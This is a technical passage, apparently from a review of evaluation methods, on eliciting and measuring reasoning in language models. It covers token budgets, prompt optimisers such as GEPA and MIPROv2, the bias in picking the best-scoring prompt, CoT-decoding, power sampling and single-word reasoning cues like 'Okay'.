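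The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models make better use of additional tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over the token budget and comparing generations of models over the same range of budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound.

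### When reasoning cannot be switched off

With the strongest current models, an evaluator can no longer get a baseline by turning reasoning off. Anthropic's developer documentation shows that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject requests with thinking disabled, although the smaller Haiku 5.5 accepts them at high effort or below. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as that model's lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI still offers "none" on the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra.

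Asking for a direct answer may not prevent reasoning either. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests the phrase "Answer directly without deliberating" for discouraging reasoning, but notes that it didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Asking such a model for only the answer shortens the visible reply but can leave the reasoning before it intact. The length of the visible reply then doesn't show whether the model reasoned, so *w* is only useful if it includes the hidden reasoning tokens.

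Two older models whose reasoning could still be switched off show that a letter-only instruction can give a misleading baseline. On Ku's law school questions, telling GPT-5 to reply with only a letter lowered its score by 0.2 points. An evaluator who used that score as the direct-answer baseline would conclude that reasoning added almost nothing. But switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 95.5%, which nearly quadrupled its error rate. Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 95.4%, almost entirely on the logical reasoning questions. These differences may still understate the effect of reasoning, because the set-up doesn't seem to have stopped the models from working through the problem in the visible reply.

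A forced baseline is possible only if the developer lets the evaluator begin the model's reply. Lei and colleagues used one for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested, but not for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Beginning the visible reply would also not help if the model had already done hidden reasoning.

For a model that always reasons, the evaluator can compare low effort with high effort, but this measures only the gain from more reasoning, which can be much smaller than the gain from reasoning at all. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which has a "none" setting, and found that moving from "none" to "low" raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by 20.6 points. An evaluator cannot measure that gain on a model whose lowest setting is "low".

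## Having a program write the prompt

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for the instructions and worked examples that give a model its best score on a set of practice questions. It could make a score depend less on one person's skill at writing prompts. But somebody still has to set up the search, and the winning prompt's practice score usually overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

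### How the search works

Most optimisers follow some version of these steps.

1. A person writes a starting instruction, chooses a scoring rule and divides the questions into training, validation and test sets.
2. The program runs the model on the training questions and keeps the replies that reached the correct answer. These replies become candidate worked examples.
3. A language model, often a stronger one than the model under test, writes new versions of the instruction.
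4. The program builds prompts from these parts, scores them on the validation questions and keeps the best.
5. The evaluator runs the winning prompt once on the test set, which played no part in the search.

The second step saves the evaluator from writing solutions by hand. But it checks only the final answer, so a reply that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning can also become an example.

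The simplest optimiser searches only over examples and leaves the instruction unchanged. It draws small sets of the model's correct replies at random, scores the model with each set and returns the best one. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) used this random search as a baseline for MIPRO, an optimiser that also searches over instructions. MIPRO gives a language model a summary of the data and some correct replies, and asks it for several instructions. A statistical model then predicts from the results so far which combinations of instruction and examples will score well. The program tries those combinations on small batches of questions and occasionally rescores the best-scoring ones on the full set. The later version is called MIPROv2.

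GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) learns from written feedback as well as scores. It runs a prompt on a few training questions and shows the replies, the scores and any error messages to a language model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same questions, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation question, so a prompt that solves unusual questions can remain a candidate despite a mediocre average. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

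One of GEPA's starting prompts, for a step that searches Wikipedia, was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final version filled most of a page and included advice such as searching for the wider region if the first search found only a small parish. Such advice gives the model part of the method, just as advice written by a person would.

An optimiser can also return a worse prompt than the one it started with. On AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27% to 32%, but MIPROv2 lowered it to 20%.

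### What optimisers added to a public leaderboard

HELM normally gives every model the same prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) combined HELM with DSPy, a framework for building and optimising prompts, and tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The first method was HELM's own prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. The second put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout, and the third added a request for a chain of thought. The fourth and fifth kept that request and added random search over examples and MIPROv2, respectively.

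| Average over seven benchmarks, in per cent | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | Chain of thought | Random search | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
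| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

Using the best method for each model raised scores by about 6 points on average and changed the ranking of models on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o was 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash with HELM's prompt but 6.5 points ahead when each model had its best prompt.

Nearly all of the gain came from asking for a chain of thought. The average score across all models and benchmarks was 61.4% with DSPy's layout, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the two optimisers. The optimisers' prompts added more than 1,700 tokens to every question, compared with 164 for chain of thought. The only reasoning model, o3 Mini, gained nothing from being asked to reason. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained about one point more with the optimisers than with chain of thought.

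*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the edits that optimisers make. Adding step-by-step reasoning correlated with better results on logical tasks, while making the prompt more complex correlated with worse results in mathematics. The edits may not have caused these differences.

An effect of layout can also be mistaken for an effect of optimisation. On GPQA, o3 Mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 0.6 points with HELM's prompt to 4.3 points with each model's best prompt. But DSPy's layout alone widened the lead to 4.5 points, raising o3 Mini from 57.6% to 66.6% and Claude from 57.0% to 62.1%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of more than four points, so some of the change may be noise.

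Aali and colleagues used test scores to choose the best method for each model, which makes the 6-point gain slightly too high. Chain of thought gained 5.7 points without this selection.

The same tables show MIPROv2 clearly failing with Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt, 68.5% with chain of thought and only 56.5% with MIPROv2. An evaluator who used MIPROv2 for every model would have placed Llama 12 points behind Qwen3 4B, which is about 18 times smaller, although Llama was 2 points ahead with chain of thought.

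MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this benchmark. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on 35 questions is 8 points, so luck could easily decide which prompt won. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reported that choosing a prompt using only a few examples had about a 27% chance of reducing accuracy by about 13%, compared with an average prompt. But the small validation set can't be the whole explanation, because no other model in the Stanford study had a comparable loss with the same 35 questions. Aali and colleagues ran each search only once, so a second search might have given Llama a good prompt.

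### Why the winning prompt looks too good

Suppose an optimiser tries 20 prompts on 200 validation questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with every one of them. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

Some prompts will score above 70% by luck, and the optimiser will pick the luckiest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt would therefore score about 6 points too high (1.87 × 3.2), and the evaluator would see an improvement from 70% to 76% even though the search had found no better prompt.

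The real figure is smaller because all 20 prompts are tested on the same questions, so only the questions on which they disagree can separate their scores. If an average pair disagrees on 12% of the questions, the part of the noise that differs between prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.12/400), or 1.7 points. The winning prompt's score is then about 3 points too high.

An evaluator who has saved every prompt's answers can estimate this bias without assuming that errors are independent. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and rescore every prompt on it. They subtract each prompt's gain on the original questions, so that only noise is left, and record the largest remaining gain. The average over 4,000 draws is the gain to expect from luck. In one test of detecting toxic comments,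 the best of 36 prompts appeared to gain 1.9 points, but luck alone would have produced 2.7. They measured accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst, which is noisier than overall accuracy.

When a program searches for a better prompt, the gain it measures may be mostly luck, especially if it tests many candidates on few questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) used two optimisers to improve DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500. Each measured a gain of 6.0 points on the questions it used to choose between candidates. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, had tested 20 edits on 50 questions. In a simulation where no edit truly helped, the best of 20 still typically appeared to gain 6.2 points, and SkillOpt's gain shrank to 0.4 points on the test set. GEPA had compared only three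 prompts on 100 questions, where a 6.0-point gain would rarely occur by luck. Its prompt raised test accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%.

The bias can be very large when there are very few validation questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran GEPA on Qwen3.5-4B with 16 validation questions and checked the results on 600 others.

| GEPA with 16 validation questions | Apparent gain, in points | Gain on 600 other questions |
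|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's reported progress more accurate, but it didn't lead to better prompts. On TREC, however, MIPROv2 found better prompts with more questions, gaining 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

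Scoring the winning prompt on questions that the search never used removes the bias. The prompt won partly by luck on the validation questions, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separate set is necessary even though the model learned nothing from the validation questions. The bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. An evaluator who tries five winning prompts on the test set and reports the best one brings the bias back.

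The held-out score still has ordinary noise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared, but the typical error in the estimated gain was still 5.7 points. Detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

### What the human author still decides

The starting text can affect the result even after a long search. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accidentally wrote "versicolour" instead of "versicolor" in an instruction for classifying irises, and tested both spellings. After random search over examples, Llama-3-8B scored 94% with the correct spelling and 59% with the wrong one. The data set has three species in equal numbers, so the model was probably copying the misspelling and losing nearly all the points for one species. With MIPRO, which can rewrite the instruction, it scored 89% with the correct spelling and 69% with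 the wrong one. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers have trouble working out the rules of a complex task without a handwritten starting prompt.

The scoring rule is another human choice. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, optimised a prompt for finding faulty code with GPT-4o mini. They ran the same optimiser twice, scoring prompts first by the share of faulty code caught and then by the share of all verdicts that were right. Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with the first rule, which did not penalise false alarms, and to 82% with the second.

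The choice of optimiser can change which model ranks first. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models solving chess puzzles. These are the results for the three strongest models.

| Puzzles solved, in per cent | Starting prompt | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
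| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 31.7 (found no better prompt) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

Flash Lite ranks third with prompts optimised by GEPA, but first with those optimised by SIMBA, which adds both examples and short rules. None of the six optimisers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score, and one that only adds examples lowered it to 23.2%.

Whoever runs the optimiser also sets the search budget and splits the data into training and validation sets. Aali and colleagues allowed 16 trials for random search and 13 for MIPROv2, while Agrawal and colleagues let GEPA run the model between about 1,800 and 7,100 times per task. A bigger budget makes the optimiser more likely to find a good prompt, but also more likely to find one that scores well by chance. Moving questions from validation to training gives the optimiser more material for examples but makes its choice of prompt noisier.

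An optimiser therefore moves much of the author's influence from the wording of the prompt to the set-up of the search. This is still an improvement over writing prompts by intuition, because another evaluator can rerun the search from a list of settings. Running it several times also shows how much the result depends on chance. For current reasoning models, though, the Stanford results give little reason to expect a large gain over a plain prompt.

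### One prompt per model or one prompt for all

Companies often tune a prompt to the model they use. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that evaluators choosing a model for an application should do the same for each model they compare. They optimised a separate prompt for each of five models on eight data sets and compared the models' rankings before and after. The average rank correlation was 0.23, which means nearly four in ten pairs of models swapped order. They ran each optimisation only once, so noise may account for some of the changes, and they tested no reasoning models.

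According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's designers used one simple prompt because they wanted to encourage models that work well without "model-specific incantations". Most people don't optimise the questions they type into a chatbot, so results from a common prompt are closer to what they will experience.

A prompt optimised on one model may not work as well on others. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports a grammar-correction test in which Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 with its own optimised prompt and 23.6 with Gemini's. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the group Gemma 3 12B had handled worst, but none of those gains held on either of two other models. Prompts do sometimes transfer well. Those that GEPA optimised on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. On the chess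 puzzles, prompts optimised on another model helped in 31 of 49 cases and hurt in 16.

Giving each model its own prompt is fair only if the prompt search is comparable for every model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. They could put any of the six in first place by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst. Even when the other models kept their default prompts, choosing the best prompts for one model moved it from fifth to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this selective reporting "prompt hacking" and note that it can be unintentional, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

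A search can also make a model look worse. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score without changing the task. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions, and the score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of its answer.

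When choosing a model to deploy with a tuned prompt, it makes sense to optimise the prompt separately for each candidate, using the same starting text, data, optimiser and budget. A model can still lose because the optimiser suits it badly, so repeating the comparison with a second optimiser is a useful check. For a general comparison of reasoning, a common prompt that lets every model reason in writing is the better default, because it produced almost all of the gain in the Stanford study and makes it harder to favour a particular model.

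## Drawing out reasoning without instructions: decoding and opening words

A base model often answers a reasoning question with a bare number, even when it could have worked the answer out, because that is its most probable reply. Evaluators usually try to change this by rewording the prompt. They can also leave the prompt alone and either change how the program picks tokens or supply the first word or two of the reply.

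### Trying ten first tokens

Wang and Zhou introduced this approach in 2024 with CoT-decoding, short for chain-of-thought decoding. It has four steps.

1. Put the question in the plain "Q: … A:" layout and list the ten tokens that the model rates most probable as the start of its reply.
2. Start one reply with each of these tokens and continue each reply by greedy decoding.
3. Find the final answer in each reply and calculate the model's margin for it.
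4. Return the answer with the largest margin.

The margin measures how strongly the model preferred the answer it wrote to the next best alternative:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂).

The sum runs over the n tokens of the final answer. At each token, p₁ is the probability of the model's first choice and p₂ that of its second. Suppose a model writes "60" as two tokens, "6" and "0". If the top two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.26 at the first token and 0.41 and 0.39 at the second, the margin is (0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03. These probabilities are invented, but PaLM-2 Large had a margin of about this size when it gave the wrong answer to the question about 16 glasses.

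| Rank of the first token | PaLM-2 Large's reply | Answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | The price alone | $60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The number alone | $60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | One sentence stating the price | $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence stating the price | $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 16 × 5 = 80; 40% off eight glasses saves 16; 80 − 16 = 64 | $64 | 0.994 |

A vote among the ten replies would have given $60, the most common answer. Selecting by margin gives $64, probably because the written calculation leaves little doubt about which number comes next. The correct reply was the last of the ten, so an evaluator who looked at only the first nine would probably have reported the wrong answer.

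Wang and Zhou read the highest-margin replies to 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88% of them. Accuracy on these questions was 72% for the highest-margin replies, 44% for greedy decoding, and 37% for the replies with the highest overall probability.

On the full benchmark, CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8%. The table compares CoT-decoding with other ways of using the two base models, including a majority vote among ten sampled answers.

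| Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent | Replies per question | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote | 10 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT-decoding | 10 | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 1 | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt and majority vote | 10 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt and CoT-decoding, adding up the margins for each answer | 10 | 48.4 | 87.0 |

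The vote helped little because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer. CoT-decoding forces the replies to start differently. But for PaLM-2 Large, a simple step-by-step prompt used a tenth as many replies and still did better than CoT-decoding. CoT-decoding is therefore more useful as evidence that a model can reason without being told to than as a way to get the highest score.

That evidence is weaker for artificial tasks. With two possible coin flips to track, PaLM-2 Large's accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With four, it rose only from 48% to 55%. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right, and with 100 questions per level, a gain of seven points could be luck. The model often described each flip but lost track of which side was up. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose from 0% to 16%, and the model tended to calculate from left to right instead of in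 the correct order.

Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning appeared among the ten replies mainly when the solution took one or two steps. For harder problems, they had to examine more first tokens. A model that fails with the top ten first tokens may therefore still be able to solve the problem, since a useful opening may rank lower.

### Favouring replies that are likely as a whole

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each whole reply to a power α and draws from the result. With α = 4, which they use for reasoning tasks, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method relies on likely replies being right more often and never checks whether an answer is correct.

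Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. A small example adapted from Karan and Du's shows why that matters. In it, a model can write only three two-token replies, and α is 2.

| Reply | Original probability | Probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.44 | 0.194 |
| b, then a | 0.28 | 0.078 |
| b, then b | 0.28 | 0.078 |

The most probable reply (0.44) is the only one that begins with a. Two other replies begin with b, each with probability 0.28, so b is the more probable first token (0.56). Sampling at the equivalent low temperature squares these first-token probabilities, 0.44 and 0.56, and starts with b 62% of the time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of whole replies and starts with a 55% of the time. In a reasoning problem, power sampling helps to avoid a probable first step that leads only to unlikely continuations.

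No program can list every possible long reply, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the reply so far and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}.

Here p is the base model's probability for a version of the text, and q(new | old) is the chance of producing the new version by rewriting the old one. The q terms correct for some versions being easier to reach by rewriting. After ten attempts, the program adds the next block and starts again.

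These results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding correct answers, so that it becomes more likely to produce them.

| Accuracy, in per cent | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
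| GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning here, but lowering the temperature alone gives 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gains on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, power sampling answers about seven more questions correctly than lowering the temperature does, a difference that could easily be chance.

Power sampling also takes a lot of compute. If a reply has T tokens, a block has B tokens and the program makes N attempts per block, it generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 8.84 for the average MATH-500 reply of 679 tokens. The multiplier grows in proportion to reply length, so it would be about 88 for a reply ten times as long at the same settings.

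Later work tries to reduce the computation this requires. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain about the next token, since rewriting elsewhere mostly reproduces the same text. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids repeated rewriting by estimating how likely the possible continuations are. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several candidate replies together and copies the promising ones.

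Power sampling helped less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, while reinforcement learning raised the same models 8 to 12 points above their power-sampling scores. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 set. The share of AIME replies with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. Repetitive text can be very probable, so favouring probable text may encourage it.

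Wang and Zhou's results seem to conflict with those for power sampling, because choosing the most probable reply did worse than greedy decoding in their test. The difference in prompts probably explains this. Wang and Zhou's bare questions produced many short replies, which tend to have a higher overall probability because they have fewer token probabilities to multiply. The sample prompts that Karan and Du publish for MATH-500 include an instruction to "reason step by step", so most of the competing replies contain reasoning. Power sampling needs no worked examples or training, but its published gains on mathematics seem to have been measured with such an instruction in the prompt.

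### Inserting a word that a person chose

Base models sometimes stop before they have solved the problem. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) insert the word "Well" when ending the reply becomes one of the model's most probable next steps. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MultiArith from 15.6% to 50.6%. Part of the gain comes from getting any reply at all, since 58% of the model's wrong answers on GSM8K had been empty.

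The inserted word made a large difference.

| Inserted text | Accuracy on MultiArith, in per cent |
|---|---|
| "Well" | 50.6 |
| "Step" | 44.4 |
| "Let" | 38.3 |
| "I might be wrong." | 33.3 |
| "Wait" | 21.1 |
| Nothing | 15.6 |
| "Or" | 12.8 |
| "Keep reasoning." | 12.2 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that "Well" works because it encourages the model to continue without pushing it in a particular direction. That doesn't explain why "Step" did nearly as well, or why the clearest instruction came last. They also picked "Well" by its score on MultiArith, one of the benchmarks in their main results, so its score there is probably somewhat too high. Putting "Let's think step by step" in the prompt scored 77.2% on the same test. Their method avoids writing an instruction in the prompt, but someone still has to choose the words to insert.

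### Finding an opening without an answer key

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, use a program to search for a *token cue*, an opening of one or two tokens that makes a base model reason. The evaluator supplies the cue by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the reply and letting the model continue.

1. Using 100 practice problems, the program finds the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model is most likely to produce anyway.
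2. The model answers 30 practice problems 16 times with each opening.
3. The program drops any opening that leaves many more replies without an answer than usual.
4. It picks the opening whose answers agree with each other most.

The measure of agreement is entropy. If p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that give answer a, then

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

The entropy is 0 when all sixteen answers are identical, 1 when they split evenly between two answers, and 4 when all sixteen differ. The program averages the entropy over the 30 problems and picks the opening with the lowest average, without using the correct answers.

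For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the search selected a full stop, which the prompt lacked, followed by a blank line and the word "Okay". This cue lowered the average entropy from 1.46 to 0.44 and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. In a separate test of 500 openings, the selected cue came within 1.1 points of the best.

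In one problem, Olmo had to find how many students a school has if 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music. When the reply started with "Answer", Olmo wrote 1,002 and stopped. When it started with "Okay", Olmo reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1,251.

The search also did better than the prompt optimiser GEPA. Wang and colleagues adapted GEPA to write openings for replies and gave it correct answers to learn from. Its opening for Olmo, "Let's analyze the problem carefully.", scored 67% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B, GEPA wrote a 64-token paragraph that scored 79%, while the two-token cue "Alright," scored 87%. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA only once per model, so another run might have narrowed the gap.

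Agreement can mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Starting Olmo's reply with "Problem" also made its answers agree more than usual, with an entropy of 0.80, but accuracy was only 6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening with the most agreement was the end-of-text marker. It makes sense to check the opening with the most agreement on a few dozen problems with known answers.

### Whether the cue only makes replies longer

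The cue lengthened Olmo's average reply from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so the gain could come from the extra length. Wang and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- Some of the 20 candidate openings produced replies twice as long as the cue did, yet scored below no opening at all.
- Ten randomly chosen openings also made replies longer. They scored between 27% and 47%, compared with 42% for no opening and 77% for the cue in the same test.
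- When the researchers cut every reply off at the same length and marked what was left, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward.
- Without the cue, Olmo needed a majority vote among nine replies, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one reply with it.

Given these checks, length probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The content of the replies matters more. The model used phrases for checking its own work in 97% of replies that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

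Inserting the word "Okay" may not be essential. Inserting only the full stop and blank line scored 77%, because Olmo nearly always wrote "Okay" next. Without any inserted text, it began 56% of its replies with a single line break instead, and only a quarter of those were correct. The position of "Okay" also matters. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph scored about 70%, but inserting it later scored 30% or less, which was worse than not inserting it.

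### How much of the gain from training an opening recovers

If an opening raises a base model's score, some of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning may come from making that opening more common. After Wang and colleagues trained Olmo, it was more likely to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", and the trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens.

They then had one version of Olmo write the opening and the other continue. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

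| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7 |

On this benchmark, the opening accounts for nearly all of the difference between the trained model and the base model. When the trained model had to continue the base model's opening, it did only slightly better than the base model.

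On harder problems, the cue recovers less. The last column divides the gain from the cue by the gain from reinforcement learning.

| Olmo-3-7B, accuracy in per cent | No cue | Cue | After reinforcement learning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| AMC 2023 (school competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 70% |
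| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% |

Qwen3-14B didn't follow this pattern. With the cue, it scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 26.6% of the version Wang and colleagues had trained. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so percentages on them are rough.

Zhang and colleagues found that an opening word recovered a smaller share of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Starting Qwen3-4B-Base's replies with "Alright" raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 19.3%, so the opening recovered 35% of the gain. To examine later parts of the reply, they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. The fixed rules they tried for inserting words such as "Wait"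 did not have the same effect.

The 35% may underestimate what an opening can do, because Zhang and colleagues took "Alright" from the trained model's usual openings, whereas Wang and colleagues used a search and found "To determine" for the same base model. Even so, both studies suggest that on hard problems an opening alone often leaves a large part of the gain unexplained. The wider dispute over what reinforcement learning adds doesn't depend on openings alone.

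### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

"Okay" gives no information about how to solve a problem, but it was the first word of 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, the selected text used in a late stage of a base model's training. Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated part of the training to test whether this pattern made the cue work.

In one version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. They kept the starting checkpoint and data order the same, then tested each model with different openings placed after the full stop and blank line.

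| Accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | Also "Question:" replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

With the original text, when a reply began with "Chicken", the model turned an algebra problem into one about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" to mean the bird in ordinary sentences. "Okay" still led the model to reason after the first edit, probably because the model had linked the word to reasoning in earlier training. After the second edit, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of answering the one it had.

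The scores are low because these runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training data. With the full amount, "Chicken" scored 77%, compared with 18% for the unedited model at the same stage. Similar edits worked on SmolLM3-3B, a small model from another developer.

The researchers made the same kind of edit to an instruction. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, throughout the mid-training text, and then put one phrase or the other in the prompt.

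| Accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4 | 16.5 |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase worked as well as the real one. This is weaker evidence than the "chicken" result, because all four scores are low and the experiment didn't test a prompt that had neither phrase. But the experiment does show that a phrase can gain its effect from the text around it in training, even if the phrase doesn't describe how to reason.

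An opening word can work well even if it is rare in the training data. "Hmm" opened only 13 of about 148,600 reasoning examples, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". The model may have learned what similar words have in common, or learned "Hmm" earlier in training. An evaluator therefore can't find the best phrase just by counting first words in the training data, even when the developer publishes that data.

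An opening phrase that seems natural to an evaluator may work for one model and fail on another. "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36 points but lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by 3. Under the same prompt, none of the openings Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much, and the scoring rule could find no answer in 94% of its replies. When the prompt included four worked examples, Llama scored 19%, and "Okay" lowered that to 15%. A comparison that uses the same opening phrase for every model may therefore partly measure which models' training text contained that phrase.

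A model can also need a cue under one prompt but not another. After reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training. With another ordinary prompt, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 54%, and adding the cue raised that to 92%. An evaluator who used the second prompt without the cue would have underestimated the model by more than 35 points.

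### The choices that remain

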